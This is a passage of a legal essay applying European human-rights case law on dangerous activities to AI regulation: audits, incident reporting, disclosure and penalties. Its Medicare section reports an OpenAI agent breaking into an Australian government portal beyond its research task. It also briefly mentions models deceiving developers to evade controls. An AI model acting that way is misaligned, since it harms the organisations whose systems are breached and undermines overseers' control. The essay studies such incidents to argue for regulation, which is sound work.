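The Court has apparently never decided whether a state may delegate the inspection of a hazardous activity. *Cevrioğlu* gives some support to delegation. The Court quoted guidance from the International Labour Organization, under which an authority should either provide inspection services with adequate resources or "satisfy itself that appropriate inspection is carried out". On this view, someone else may carry out the inspection, but the state must make sure that it happens and is good enough. The guidance does not bind states, however, and the Court quoted it to show why inspections matter, without discussing who should do them.

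*O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014) shows the danger of leaving supervision to private bodies. A teacher had sexually abused a girl at a publicly funded school managed by the Catholic Church. Ireland left complaints about teachers mainly to the church managers, and its own inspectors concentrated on the quality of teaching. An earlier complaint about the same man had reached the manager but no state authority. The Grand Chamber found a violation of Article 3, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment, and said that a state cannot escape its duties to schoolchildren by delegating them to private bodies. The case concerned children and Article 3 rather than Article 2, but its reasoning applies fairly naturally to a dangerous industry.

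European countries already rely on private inspectors in some dangerous fields. Manufacturers of many medical devices choose and pay the body that certifies their devices. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, though it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. New EU legislation made unannounced visits compulsory the same year. The scandal shows how little an inspection may reveal if the company knows the date and the inspector examines mainly paperwork.

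The best argument for private AI auditors is that governments cannot hire enough experts. The same shortage makes independence difficult. Since working on the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, one contributor has joined California's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but it shows how easily experts move between AI companies and the bodies that supervise them. The report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI.

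An auditor paid by the developer may still provide adequate supervision. It matters more who chooses the auditor, who can dismiss it and who sees its findings first. If the developer controls all three, an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A state could instead charge developers a fee to fund the audits and assign the auditors itself.

Delegation should therefore be compatible with Article 2 if the state approves the auditors, receives their full reports, repeats some of their checks and can act on what they find. The state would also need enough experts to recognise a poor audit. A law that only required developers to hire an auditor and keep the report would probably fall short, since nobody in government would know whether the system worked. This is an argument from the case law, and the Court might allow states more freedom.

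### Who answers when the AI Office fails?

The EU's treaties have required it to join the Convention since 2009, but in 2014 its Court of Justice rejected the first draft agreement. Negotiators provisionally agreed on a revised text in March 2023. As of December 2026, the EU does not appear to have joined, and all the Convention states would have to ratify an agreement before it could.

If the AI Office overlooked an obvious danger in a model that later caused deaths in France, the victims' relatives could not sue the EU in Strasbourg, and a case against France might also fail. In *Connolly v. 15 Member States* (2008), a former Commission official complained about how the EU's courts had handled his dismissal. The Strasbourg Court rejected the complaint because no member state had taken part in the decision. The *Bosphorus* presumption did not apply, since it protects a state that has itself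 acted to comply with EU law.

The relatives could respond with *Matthews v. the United Kingdom* (1999), in which the Court said that states remain responsible for Convention rights after they transfer powers to the EU. France agreed to let the Commission alone supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act. If that system could not protect life, the relatives could argue that France should not have relied on it. But they would probably have to show a serious defect in the system itself, such as no power to inspect dangerous tests, because one mistake by the AI Office would look much more like *Connolly*.

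They would do better to complain about what France could have done itself. EU law does not prevent France from protecting its hospitals' computers, inspecting the systems that hospitals use or investigating computer crime. National authorities can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their own work requires it. If French officials knew about the danger and never asked, the failure would be their own, and the *Bosphorus* presumption would not excuse it.

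## How must faults be found and the public informed?

A supervisor can correct only the faults it knows about. In paragraph 90 of *Öneryıldız*, the Court also calls for procedures to find faults and stresses the public's right to information.

The procedures must cover both technical faults, such as the missing gas drains at Ümraniye, and human errors, such as the city council's inaction there. Otherwise an accident report could describe a technical fault in detail and leave out the manager who ignored it. The Court did not say who must run the procedures. They could include inspections, compulsory incident reports and protection for employees who speak up.

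The right to information comes from *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), an Article 8 case about people living near a chemical factory. In *Öneryıldız*, the European Court of Human Rights said that people may also rely on this right, "in principle", to protect their lives. Mr Öneryıldız's lawyer argued that a state could not leave its poorest and least educated citizens to find out about dangers to their lives for themselves.

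Under paragraph 108, however, informing the public does not excuse a state's failure to take practical measures. A warning about methane would have helped the families at Ümraniye only if they had somewhere else to live, while gas drains would have protected them in their homes. By analogy, a state could not meet its duty by having developers announce that their models can attack hospital computers, because patients do not choose a hospital for its software and cannot choose one at all in an emergency. A law that relies mainly on publication, as California's SB 53 does, can therefore be only part of an adequate framework.

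*Vilnes*, the case of the North Sea divers, shows that a lack of information can breach the Convention by itself, at least under Article 8. *Öneryıldız* does not settle this point, because Turkey had failed in so many other ways.

### The divers' tables

According to the Council of Europe's *Vilnes and others v. Norway*, the diving companies used decompression tables that brought divers back to normal pressure quickly because slow decompression was expensive.

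In a June 1984 letter quoted in the judgment, Norway's Petroleum Directorate called the differences between the companies' decompression tables "disturbing". The fastest and slowest tables differed by almost a week for a return from 1,000 feet. The fastest was quicker than a schedule other companies kept for abandoning a dive in a serious emergency.

The Directorate wrote this to a medical advisory committee, but the authorities do not appear to have told the divers. Norwegian regulations had let the Directorate demand the tables since 1978. A Norwegian court found that the Directorate's employees had not reviewed the tables because they did not understand them.

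The Court held that the right to information covers risks at work and is not limited to risks that have already materialised, rejecting Norway's arguments on both points. Norway also argued that divers normally knew their own table and could compare it with others when they changed employer, but the Court found that they would have learned about the differences only by chance, which was not enough for informed consent.

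As Strasbourg Observers points out, nobody had refused to show these divers the tables. The judgment therefore extends the state's duty from giving access on request to making sure that people receive essential information. The state can either supply this information itself or compel companies to disclose it. The Court suggested that Norway could have done so when it authorised or inspected dives. It also thought that scientific uncertainty about long-term effects called for more caution.

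The divers won on this point alone, and only under Article 8. The Court saw no separate issue under Article 2, because the main problem was the long-term effect on their health and Norway's failings had not exposed them to life-threatening experiences. Their other complaints failed:

- The Court accepted the Norwegian courts' view that the general rules and supervision had been responsible.
- It found no fault in the state's handling of the test dives in which three of the men took part.
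- It found no inhuman or degrading treatment under Article 3.
- It declared Mr Vilnes's complaints about discrimination, unfair proceedings and an unfinished police investigation inadmissible.
- It refused compensation for lost earnings, because the evidence did not link them closely enough to the missing information.

Judge Nordén, joined by Judge Lorenzen, dissented from the finding on Article 8, as the text on the research site Lexploria shows.

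*Vilnes* is much stronger authority on informing people than on finding faults. The Norwegian courts had found that the authorities probably lacked a complete picture of diving accidents because of "deficient reporting". The Strasbourg Court repeated this finding but still held that Norway's general efforts met its obligations under Articles 2 and 8. A state with otherwise serious safety rules may therefore meet its obligations despite some gaps in its accident reports, but its position is weaker if its officials know about a danger and the people exposed to it do not.

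### When nobody has mapped the danger

*Cannavacciuolo*, the 2025 judgment on illegal waste dumping in Campania, deals with a hazard whose extent nobody had properly established. The affected area covers 90 municipalities with 2.9 million inhabitants. Seven parliamentary commissions investigated the dumping between 1995 and 2018, and noted rising cancer rates as early as 1996.

Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, sets out what the Court required of Italy under Article 2:

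- assess the problem comprehensively, by establishing which areas were contaminated, with what and how badly;
- manage the risks that the assessment revealed;
- investigate the effects on people's health;
- combat the illegal dumping;
- give the people affected timely information.

The Court treated the assessment as the primary obligation. Italy had known about the dumping for about two decades without looking systematically for the polluted areas. It took no legislative steps on the health effects until 2013 and did not start carrying them out until mid-2016. It had no "comprehensive and accessible communication strategy" for residents, and it kept some of the evidence officially secret until 2013. In *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, set up independent monitoring and create a public information platform.

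Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) interprets the judgment as relying on the precautionary principle to date Italy's duty from the 1990s, before the health risks were well established. This weakens Stoyanova's argument that the framework duty covers only known or knowable risks. But nobody seriously thought that burning toxic waste was safe, and the main scientific doubt was about how far the pollution had harmed particular people. The judgment supports a duty to investigate an AI danger once there are real signs of it, but gives much weaker support to a duty to act on every danger someone can imagine.

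Verfassungsblog argues, rightly it seems, that the criminal source of the waste should not limit the duty, which should depend on whether there is a serious danger to life. A government might also object that AI companies are lawful businesses, whereas the waste came from criminals who operated outside any regulation, and the Court did bear that background in mind. But a state can map a lawful industry more easily than a criminal one, since it can order the companies to report.

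Italy's seven inquiries show that a state can collect a great deal of information and still not understand a hazard clearly. An AI regulator would have to compare reports from different developers, look for patterns and follow them up. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to decide how to sort incident information, and will need to ensure that enough of it reaches the government.

### What developers must disclose

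The main AI laws and proposals differ most in what counts as a reportable incident and how quickly a developer must report it.

| Instrument | What must be reported | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
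| EU Code of Practice | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | The same | 2 to 15 days after the company learns that its model was involved; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly ones that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
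| RAISE Act as amended | Apparently much the same as SB 53 | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's draft | Major safety incidents | Department of Commerce | Unconfirmed for developers |

SB 53 does not require developers to report many of the faults that a regulator would want to know about. They must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Under a similar definition for waste tips, Turkey would not have required a report on the methane at Ümraniye until after the explosion.

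Aviation law is better designed for prevention. Under a 2014 EU regulation, pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report events that might have endangered an aircraft, normally within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. To satisfy the last part of paragraph 90, a Convention state would do well to require AI developers to report near misses too, such as an agent escaping from a test without doing damage.

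Unlike incident reports, model reports are supposed to show what might go wrong. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and Baker Botts says that Anthropic's draft would also require public reports on new models. In Europe, the fullest report goes to the AI Office, and signatories to the Code publish a summary if others need it to assess or reduce systemic risks.

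Reports triggered by a release do not cover models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public does not see these summaries.

Developers may redact the documents they publish. SB 53 lets them remove trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The European Code allows similar cuts in published summaries. Regulators in both places receive more than the public does. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. What Anthropic's draft would let companies withhold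 is unconfirmed.

Employees are often the best source on errors by "those responsible at different levels", since senior managers have little reason to report their own. The rules on whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger at their own workplace, vary a good deal:

- In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wide range of workers, including contractors, and in some circumstances people who go to the press.
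- SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or within the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.
- The RAISE Act is not known to contain whistleblower rules of its own, so employees in New York would have to rely on general labour law.
- Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, but it is unconfirmed which employees and which reports it would cover.

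Much like its incident rules, SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover dangers that are serious but less than catastrophic. An engineer who sees such a danger may have to rely on general employment law, and few people will risk their jobs without knowing whether the law protects them.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. In the Medicare portal, it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had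 seen patient records.

The incident is documented well enough to show what the reporting deadlines would have achieved, although Australia is not a Convention state and nobody is known to have been in danger. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
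| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told by about this date | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of the incident | 97 |

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia what it had found. It later said that it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

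If Australia had adopted New York's 72-hour deadline, and time had run from 12 August, notice would have been due by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it was given. The European Code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach would have brought notice forward by 24 days, and California's fifteen days by 14. The AI Act itself sets no fixed deadline, though a company would find it hard to describe 29 days as "without undue delay". Anthropic's draft has a 72-hour limit for outside evaluators who learn of an imminent risk, but the intrusion was long over by August.

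These savings assume that OpenAI would have had to report the incident at all, which depends on how each law defines a reportable incident. Under SB 53 it probably would not have had to, because nobody died or was injured and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI. The amended RAISE Act would probably give the same result. Under the European rules, it would depend on whether the breach was "serious" and whether the AI Act covers a model the company was using internally.

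A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the intrusion. The company found it only because the July attack on Hugging Face had led it to review billions of earlier runs. If the time limit starts on discovery, a developer that checks its records slowly gets longer to report. A law could require developers to monitor agents that can reach the internet and to review any alarms within a set time. The Australian government's own systems had not detected the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

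Reports under the existing laws would also have gone to Brussels, California or New York, while the people who could repair the portal were in Canberra. None of these laws is known to require a developer to warn an organisation whose systems its model has broken into. General cybersecurity laws often require the organisation under attack to report the incident, but it can't do so if it hasn't noticed the attack. A developer should therefore have to tell the victim directly, through a channel that somebody monitors closely. Services Australia checked its inbox once a day, and the email waited almost 36 hours.

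Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported on 10 November that the government would make AI companies report such incidents, under legislation planned for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so. The government's review had only advised it to "consider" compulsory reports with fixed time limits. But the review's wording covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). If the statute keeps that scope, it will cover near misses that SB 53 leaves out.

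### Is it enough to tell the regulator?

Full publication can be dangerous. If OpenAI had publicly described the portal's weakness in August, criminals could have used it before Services Australia repaired it. Security researchers usually tell the owner of a faulty system first and publish the details after a repair. Some details should probably never be published, such as the exact instructions that made a model help with a biological weapon.

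Confidentiality also makes people more willing to report. European aviation law restricts the use of incident reports for this reason, though authorities publish the lessons they draw from them. A developer that expects every report to reach the press or be used as evidence in a lawsuit will be tempted to define incidents narrowly.

*Vilnes* nevertheless makes it hard to argue that a confidential report is enough. By 1984 the Norwegian regulator had most of the tables and understood that the differences between them were alarming. The Court found a violation because the divers did not have that information. It gave no weight to the companies' wish to protect their competitive position.

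If patients' lives depend on a hospital disconnecting a vulnerable system or a software company repairing one, the better view is that the state must warn the organisations able to take those steps, though the Court has not decided this. A government could argue that *Vilnes* is different because it concerned a small group of workers who had to decide whether to accept a risk. Hardly anyone can make a comparable decision about a frontier model, and a general announcement that AI may be dangerous gives people nothing to act on. The distinction is reasonable, but it affects who should receive the information more than whether the state may withhold it.

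Confidential reporting should therefore be compatible with the Convention if the regulator has to pass on essential information in time for people to use it. This arrangement is consistent with *Vilnes*, since the state may supply the information itself. The regulator could warn a hospital within hours, tell the public what happened once the danger of imitation has passed, and withhold the technical method for longer. SB 53 provides much less. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymized summary of incidents, which might reveal a trend but would come far too late to protect anyone from a particular fault.

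Trade secrets are a weaker reason than security for withholding information. The divers in *Vilnes* needed to know whether a decompression table was fast or cautious, and the public may similarly need to know that a model failed a safety test or that its developer skipped one. A company can usually disclose this without revealing how it built the model. Where it cannot, *Vilnes* suggests that people's need to assess a serious risk should prevail, although the Court has not yet had to weigh a well-supported trade secret claim against the right to life.

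Governments have their own reasons for keeping quiet. The documents described by Information Age show that Australian officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. The government later published its review's 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them. Some findings may describe weaknesses in government computers that attackers could still use. That would be a good reason to withhold those passages, but not an account of who knew what and when. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court counted official secrecy against Italy.

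## What sanctions are strong enough to deter?

A company that must report its own faults will weigh the consequences of reporting against those of keeping quiet, and sanctions can change its decision. Paragraph 89 of *Öneryıldız* calls for a framework that provides "effective deterrence", and the Court applies this as two separate duties. A state must enforce its safety rules before anyone dies and respond adequately after a death, and it can fulfil one duty while breaching the other.

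### A driver with 35 entries in the police records

On 7 July 2012, a drunk businessman drove through a red light in Zagreb and killed a motorcyclist. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Smiljanić v. Croatia* (2021), the police had registered him 35 times since March 2000 (32 in another passage of the judgment) for offences such as speeding and drink-driving. Seventeen of the offences led to fines of 13 to 130 euros. The authorities took his licence away twice, once for three months and once for three days. They dropped nine cases because the legal time limit had passed, and another because the police had mishandled it.

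Croatia had a good opportunity to stop him after he drove drunk in October 2010. The police ordered him to give up his licence for nine months, but he challenged the order. In June 2011 a court fined him about 260 euros and let him keep the licence, because it wrongly believed he had no earlier convictions. A higher court quashed that judgment, and the retrial was still unfinished when he killed the motorcyclist.

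Croatian law allowed the authorities to confiscate or annul a licence and to order treatment for alcohol abuse. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 2 because the authorities had not made these rules work, not because the rules themselves were inadequate. They had kept imposing small fines that "obviously had no deterrent effect".

Croatia asked what else it could have done. The Court mentioned several measures, including a longer confiscation, compulsory retraining and heavier penalties, but did not say which Croatia should have chosen. As usual under the framework duty, the motorcyclist's family did not have to prove that any of these measures would have saved him, or that anyone could have identified him as a likely victim.

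The Court judged the fines by their effect on the driver's behaviour. By analogy, a regulator that keeps fining a developer for the same breach would have to explain why it did not try something stronger. Some of the measures the Court mentioned, such as treatment, could have reduced the danger even if no punishment would have deterred the driver.

*Smiljanić* is less helpful on how high a law's maximum penalty must be, because Croatian officials had strong powers and failed to use them. If a law allowed only small fines, the defect would be in the law itself. The Court has not decided such a case, but it would be hard to call a framework an effective deterrent if officials had nothing stronger to use after fines failed.

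### The trial of the two mayors

Under paragraphs 91 to 96 of *Öneryıldız*, a state that may be responsible for a death does not always have to prosecute someone. If nobody caused the death intentionally, a civil claim for compensation, an administrative remedy or even disciplinary action may be enough.

The rule is stricter for dangerous activities that public authorities are responsible for, partly because officials may be the only people who know what went wrong. According to paragraph 93, a failure to prosecute may breach Article 2, even if compensation is available, if the officials' negligence went beyond "an error of judgment or carelessness". This means that they fully realised what was likely to happen and had the power to prevent it, but did not take the necessary measures.

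The investigation must be able to lead to criminal penalties if its findings justify them, and the duty continues through the trial. Victims have no right to a conviction or to a particular sentence. But national courts should never be prepared to let life-endangering offences go unpunished, because the public might conclude that the state tolerates them.

In theory, Turkish criminal law was adequate. A person who negligently killed several people faced four to ten years in prison, and an official who neglected his duties faced three months to one year. The public prosecutor thought that both offences were relevant to the explosion at Ümraniye, but under a 1914 law an administrative council had to decide whether to prosecute officials. The council sent the mayors of Istanbul and Ümraniye for trial only for neglecting their duties. The European Court of Human Rights said it could not see why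 the case had been narrowed, and Turkey never tried to explain.

The mayor of Istanbul said in his defence that none of Turkey's 2,000 waste sites had been renovated, and the mayor of Ümraniye said that he lacked the staff to demolish illegal houses. In April 1996 the Istanbul Criminal Court convicted them both. It compared the mayors to a man who shoots into a crowd and then claims he meant to kill no one, but it also blamed the residents' own recklessness for their deaths. It gave each mayor the minimum sentence of three months in prison, converted it into a fine of about 9.70 euros, and suspended the fine.

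The Strasbourg Court called the fines derisory, but it objected more fundamentally to the charge. The mayors were convicted of neglect of duty, an offence that did not concern endangering life. The Turkish court mentioned the 39 deaths as a fact but did not decide whether the mayors were responsible for them. A larger fine for the same offence would therefore probably not have satisfied the Strasbourg Court.

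Turkey also relied on the compensation its administrative court had awarded to Mr Öneryıldız and his surviving sons. The award was about 2,077 euros for their suffering and 208 euros for household goods, and Turkey had not paid it when the Strasbourg Court gave judgment in 2004. The Court said that such a remedy could not count towards the procedural duty in this case, whatever its outcome.

### Prison sentences after Gërdec

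On 15 March 2008 an explosion at a weapons-dismantling facility in Gërdec, Albania, killed 26 people and injured about 300. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Durdaj and Others v. Albania* (2023) describes an unlicensed site where untrained families took apart artillery shells in the open air. Some witnesses had seen children of eight or nine helping their parents. The state had set up the facility, and a private company, Albademil, ran it.

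The Albanian courts tried 28 people and the company. The head of the state arms-trading company was sentenced to ten years in prison on appeal, and Albademil's site manager to twelve. Albademil's general manager received six years and nine months. All three left prison early, after serving five to seven years according to the more detailed of the judgment's two accounts.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted these sentences. It gives national courts substantial freedom to choose a punishment and intervenes only if the punishment is manifestly out of proportion to the act. None of the main defendants was convicted of homicide, but their convictions, unlike those of the Turkish mayors, expressly concerned the deaths and injuries. The Court also noted that early release is a normal part of criminal justice.

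Albania lost for other reasons. The courts had separated the families' claim for damages from the criminal trial, so the families had no right to question witnesses, offer evidence or appeal. The authorities had also failed to pursue the former defence minister properly. He regained his parliamentary immunity when he was re-elected in 2009, and prosecutors did not ask parliament to lift it again. A constitutional amendment removed the obstacle in 2012, but prosecutors did not reopen the case until 2021. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Albania* (2023) notes that the proceedings were still pending more than 14 years after the explosion.

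The company's punishment is also relevant to AI developers. The trial court fined Albademil 25 million leks, and the appeal court reduced the fine by a third. The final fine was less than 1 per cent of the property damage, which the defence ministry had estimated at 2.14 billion leks. The trial court had also banned the company from any work with munitions for ten years, which probably mattered more, because its work at Gërdec was dismantling them. The Strasbourg Court did not comment on either measure when it considered whether the sentences were adequate, so *Durdaj* is not evidence that it approves of small corporate fines.

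### When a private company causes the death

The strict rule in paragraph 93 of *Öneryıldız* concerns public officials, while the leading frontier developers are private companies. By analogy, the rule could apply to officials at an AI regulator who knew that a test was likely to kill people, could have stopped it and did nothing. It would be harder to apply to officials who had no power to intervene. The fault would then lie mainly with the state for not giving them that power.

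The European Court of Human Rights' *Sinim v. Turkey* (2017) shows that a state may also have to investigate private operators under criminal law. In August 2006, Ali Sinim travelled from Istanbul in a lorry carrying his furniture and an inflammable liquid used to keep food warm. The lorry hit another vehicle and caught fire, and he died of his burns a few days later.

The shipping papers described the liquid only as "raw materials". The lorry had no warning signs, its electrical system was unsuitable and its driver had no training in transporting dangerous goods. Turkish law prohibited carrying passengers, as Mr Sinim was, in such a vehicle. But the prosecutor treated the case as an ordinary traffic accident and blamed the driver, who had died in the fire. He later relied on an expert report that did not take account of evidence in the file, and decided not to prosecute the fuel producer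 or the transport company.

Mr Sinim's widow complained that nobody had properly investigated the companies, not that Turkey's rules or inspections were inadequate. Turkey replied that a claim for compensation was the right remedy for an unintentional death, but the claim she had brought in 2007 was still undecided.

The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that its earlier cases on dangerous activities had concerned public authorities. It still required a criminal investigation because the people responsible for the shipment seemed to have shown a "voluntary and reckless disregard of their legal duties", and the false description might have been an attempt to avoid inspection. Turkish law also made it a crime to transport certain dangerous substances without permission, even if nobody was hurt, so the authorities had to find out whether this crime had led to the death.

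In a separate opinion, reproduced by Lexploria, two of the judges said that not every accident involving dangerous substances calls for criminal proceedings, and that the Court should not suggest which Turkish offences might apply. Their first point is consistent with the majority's view, since the majority relied on the apparent recklessness and not just on the danger of the cargo. The Grand Chamber took much the same approach in *Nicolae Virgiliu Tănase v. Romania* (2019), where it said that a private person's reckless disregard of legal duties may be an exceptional circumstance that requires a criminal investigation.

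If an AI model caused a death, compensation might therefore be enough where the developer had made an honest mistake, but probably not where it had described a dangerous model as harmless to avoid a compulsory test. Between these cases, much would depend on what the company knew. If people had died in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's explanation that its leaders had misunderstood the alarm would have suggested carelessness. Another company would find that explanation harder to use now that OpenAI has published a detailed account.

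*Sinim* gives states another reason to make safety measures compulsory, because prosecutors in that case could compare the condition of the lorry with detailed rules on wiring, signs and training. An AI developer that abandons a voluntary promise has not necessarily disregarded any legal duty, however dangerous the result.

A state does not need a special AI offence to meet this part of Article 2. In the United Kingdom, for example, a company commits corporate manslaughter if the way it manages its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. The fine has no upper limit. But a general offence that applies only after a death does little to help a regulator enforce AI safety rules beforehand.

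### What the AI laws threaten

Anthropic said in May 2026 that its annual revenue run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was $47 billion. That is about $89,000 a minute, which makes the maximum penalties easier to compare.

| Instrument | Maximum penalty | Compared with a $47 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | About $1.4 billion, if the run rate were turnover |
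| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 11 minutes of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 11 and 34 minutes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unconfirmed | – |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 20 years in prison | – |

The European figure may be too high, because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which for a fast-growing company may be far below its current run rate. If that turnover were only a quarter of the run rate, the maximum fine in this example would be about $350 million. The alternative limit of 15 million euros applies to any company with a turnover below 500 million euros. A well-funded laboratory that had not yet started selling its models could therefore be fined at most 15 million euros, even if it had spent billions on training them.

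The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act. It can also fine a company that supplies misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or does not carry out corrective measures. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Only California's attorney general can ask a court to impose the penalty under SB 53. A large developer may have to pay if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Several violations could bring several penalties, so the total could exceed $1 million. But reaching $1.4 billion would take more than a thousand violations, each punished with the maximum.

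New York's legislature originally voted for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended RAISE Act cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original maximum would have equalled less than six hours of revenue in the example above.

No frontier developer is known to have received a fine or binding corrective order under any of these laws. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force, but SB 53 has applied for almost a year. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous. California is not known to have brought a case.

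Comparing this record with Croatia's would be unfair, because the laws are new and a regulator may reasonably begin with questions and warnings. Still, Croatia also had adequate sanctions on paper, and a maximum fine has little effect if companies come to believe that nobody will impose it.

### Probability multiplied by size

Economists have a simple way to estimate whether a sanction is strong enough. The American economist Gary Becker made it famous in 1968. The Court has never used it, and nothing in Article 2 requires a state to. In its basic form, a sanction deters a deliberate breach if

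*p × S > G*

where *p* is the probability that the offender will be punished, *S* is the size of the sanction and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule.

The driver in Zagreb illustrates the formula. Seventeen of his 35 recorded offences ended in fines of at most 130 euros. The average fine per recorded offence was therefore no more than about 63 euros, a small sum for a well-known businessman. Counting the offences nobody noticed would lower the average further.

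Suppose an AI developer can gain $50 million by skipping a compulsory safety measure and so releasing its model earlier. If a regulator has a one-in-five chance of discovering and punishing the breach, the sanction must exceed $250 million to deter it. California's $1 million would be far too small. Even if punishment were certain, it could outweigh only a gain below $1 million from a single violation.

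The EU's maximum fine of about $1.4 billion would deter the company in this example only if the company expected the Commission to impose at least 18 per cent of it. With the lower turnover used above, that share rises to more than 70 per cent. Deterrence therefore depends on the Commission's willingness to use its powers as well as on the maximum set in the Act.

A state can raise the probability of detection instead of the fine. If better supervision raised it from one in five to four in five, a sanction of just over $62.5 million would be enough. This is often fairer, because a company that is caught does not have to pay for all the breaches the regulator missed.

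The same reasoning shows why the penalty for concealment should be larger than the penalty for the underlying fault. Suppose a developer finds it has broken its own safety framework and would have to pay $1 million if it reported the resulting incident. If it stays silent, there is a one-in-ten chance that the authorities will find out and fine it $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for the missing report. The expected cost of silence is $200,000, so a company that considered only expected costs would stay silent unless the total penalty for being found out was more than $10 million.

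Real companies risk more than a fine, since customers may leave, victims may sue and talented employees may resign. These risks increase *S*, and they may be why developers have disclosed several incidents that no law clearly required them to report. But reputation is an unreliable substitute for a legal sanction, especially when several competitors have similar problems and customers have no better alternative.

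The formula also assumes that someone made a deliberate choice. Many accidents begin with a mistake, and a company cannot weigh the penalty for a breach it does not know about. A large fine can still help by persuading managers to spend more on finding mistakes. It may have less effect on managers who expect to leave before anyone discovers the breach, since the shareholders will then pay most of the fine.

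A Convention state that copied SB 53 could argue that its penalties were only one part of a wider system that included criminal law, claims for damages and a power to stop dangerous activities. Without those other measures, it would struggle to show that a $1 million penalty deterred the largest developers. The EU's penalties are much easier to defend as a deterrent, at least for companies with substantial revenue.

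### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has, so raising a financial penalty above the value of its assets does not deter it any further. Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could cause more damage than its assets would cover.

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If a safety measure that removed the risk cost $500 million, society would benefit overall, but the developer would lose money by paying for it.

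Making the company liable for the full trillion would not change this, since it could not pay the other $900 billion. Adding a fine would not change it either, because the victims' claims would already have exhausted the company's assets. The problem is worse for a small company, or for a large one that has put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money. In the most extreme AI risk scenarios, there might be nobody left to bring a claim.

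Punishment after the event therefore cannot fully deter the largest accidents, however efficient the courts are. This is a strong practical reason for the emphasis in *Öneryıldız* on protecting people before an activity harms anyone. Lawmakers can also try to make the threat of punishment more effective by suspending the activity, holding individuals liable or requiring insurance.

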